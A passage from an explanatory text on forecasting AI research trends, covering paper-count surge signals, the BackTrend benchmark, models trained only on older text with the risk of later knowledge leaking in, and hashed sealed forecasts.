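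Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked only for sudden growth. They extracted topics from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Some topics, such as reinforcement learning, grew steadily. Others stayed small for years and then grew very quickly. Papers on diffusion models, for example, went from almost none before 2021 to 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. The authors proposed four warning signs of such a surge:

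- the topic first reached three papers a year within the past three years;
- its number of papers grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years;
- it appeared at three or more of the five conferences;
- it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They applied the signs to 223 topics as of 2022. They counted a topic as having surged if it had at least three times as many papers in at least one of the next three years as it had in 2022.

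| | Surged | Did not surge |
|---|---|---|
| Showed all four signs | 19 | 52 |
| Did not | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 topics flagged for having all four signs, 19 surged, a *precision* of 27%. There were 30 surges in total, so the *recall* was 63%. Across all 223 topics, 13.5% surged, so a flagged topic was about twice as likely to surge as an average one. A flag on a topic that later surged gave about one bit of information. Averaged over all topics, including the false alarms and missed surges, the flags would have given only about 0.05 bits per topic, even to someone who knew these success rates in advance.

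Tripling is a lower threshold for a surge than it seems, because the five conferences accepted 2.27 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic could triple by increasing its share of papers by only about a third. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, counts as a false alarm because it grew only 2.5-fold, and its share hardly changed. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, grew 4.4-fold but did not have the first sign because it was already an established topic.

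The test is also not completely blind. Khanbayov and Kurban set the numerical thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose what to measure after looking at five famous surges. One was in 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of representing scenes, which emerged as a topic only in 2024. Knowing which topics had surged could have helped them choose predictive signs.

Using data for 2025, they found 126 topics with all four signs. If 27% of these surge, as in the test, about 34 will. The table lists some of the ones they recommend watching from 2026 to 2028.

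| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (fetching documents for a model to use in its answer) | 22 | 97 |
| Multimodal language models (which also handle images or sound) | 12 | 67 |
| Language model agents | 12 | 51 |
| State-space models | 11 | 42 |
| World models (which predict how an environment will change) | 10 | 40 |

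They suggest that the number of papers on reasoning could reach 500 or more a year by 2027, although it would have to reach 648 to triple. The list mixes methods with abilities, so papers on "reasoning" could surge whatever technique produces it. State-space models are a specific method, and many more papers on them would be encouraging for Rush's side of the argument about attention. But a large number of papers shows only that researchers are interested in a method, since many of the papers could report that it doesn't work well enough.

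These signs can't detect an invention, because a topic needs papers at several conferences before it shows all four. The 2015 and 2019 papers on diffusion would not have been enough. By 2022 there were enough, but leading image programs already used diffusion. Reasoning appears on the list made from 2025 data, a year after OpenAI released o1 and four years after Kokotajlo wrote that models would run for longer before answering. Counting papers can help someone decide which published methods to study, but the count rises only after a method has been invented.

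### Finding the faint beginnings

In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify the beginnings of a research topic while the signs are still weak. They took 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and searched papers from 2019 onwards for research directions that had started small and then grown. Two researchers checked the candidates and kept 66. Given the name of an established topic, a model had to list its early problems and methods using only evidence from before 2024.

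The best system scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that is high only if most of a system's suggestions are right and it finds most of the directions on the list. With ten suggestions per topic, no system found more than 18.5% of the listed directions. Many suggestions were plausible but too broad, too narrow or about a neighbouring subject.

These scores are low even though the task provides a list of the topics that would be established in 2024, a large hint that a real forecaster in 2023 would not have had. At least one of the models, GPT-5.4, had also trained on text from well after 2023, so limiting its evidence did not remove what it had learned in training. If a model does badly even with the outcome in its training text, the 66 directions may be hard to match rather than hard to foresee.

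The way Zhou and colleagues measured growth adds to this doubt. For 2019 to 2023, they counted papers whose summaries matched a direction. For 2024, they counted papers that cited any of the direction's early papers. They had a good reason to switch, because researchers often rename an idea as it matures. But a paper can cite an early work in passing, so the switch could make a direction seem to grow when it had not.

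### Models trained only on old texts

A cleaner test would use a model that never had access to later text. In 2024 Felix Drinkall and colleagues published Time Machine GPT, a series of small language models each trained only on text written before a certain year. Other researchers have built similar series for finance, where a model that has read about a market crash can appear to predict it. No one appears to have published a test in which such a model is asked to invent a later AI method. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test for physics, in which a model would be trained on what was known in the early twentieth century to see whether it arrives at general relativity.

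For AI methods, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2016 would be the most practical. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 140 billion pieces of text, by the rule of 20 pieces per weight, and collections of web pages from before 2017 contain more than that. The tester could describe the problem of idle graphics chips to the model and ask it for a better translation system. For a 1990 cutoff, she would have to rely much more on scanned books and journals, and the model might be too weak to design anything.

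A failure would be hard to interpret for the same reason. The tester would need to show that the model can solve design problems of similar difficulty, perhaps by removing one known method from its training text and checking whether the model can rediscover it.

A success would raise the question of leaked knowledge, which can enter in several ways:

- Web pages carry wrong dates, or their owners edit them later. A page from 2015 may contain a paragraph from 2019.
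- Developers usually finish a model by training it on example conversations. If people or models of today write those conversations, they can pass on today's ideas.
- The tester may reveal the answer in the question. Asking for "a design without recurrence" in 2016 removes most of the difficulty.
- She may also choose the answer herself. If the model writes 1,000 proposals and she picks out the one that resembles a transformer, her own knowledge has done the selecting.

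CUSP checks for leaks only by searching for names that did not exist before the cutoff, so a model that described a later method in its own words would pass. The check can't be much stricter, because a correct forecast and a leaked one may be worded identically.

### Sealed forecasts

Forecasts about the real future don't have this problem, since there is nothing to leak. Wu and colleagues have started a collection of questions whose answers nobody knew when the models replied. In one, the models had to predict when an AI system would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. A system passed 83% in May, earlier than any of the six models had predicted. Another question, about methods, is whether any architecture other than a transformer will have the top score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark by December 2028.

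A forecaster who has a detailed method in mind may not want to publish it, because a full description gives the invention away, as MacIntyre's example of the wheel shows. She can instead publish a dated *hash* of the forecast and keep the text private. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the text, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. When she reveals the text later, anyone can run the same program and confirm that she has not changed it.

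Sealing a forecast proves when the forecaster wrote it, but she could still seal many and reveal only the successes. To prevent this, she would have to register how many forecasts she was making and agree to open them all on a fixed date. Like any other forecast, each would also need a probability and a list of alternatives.
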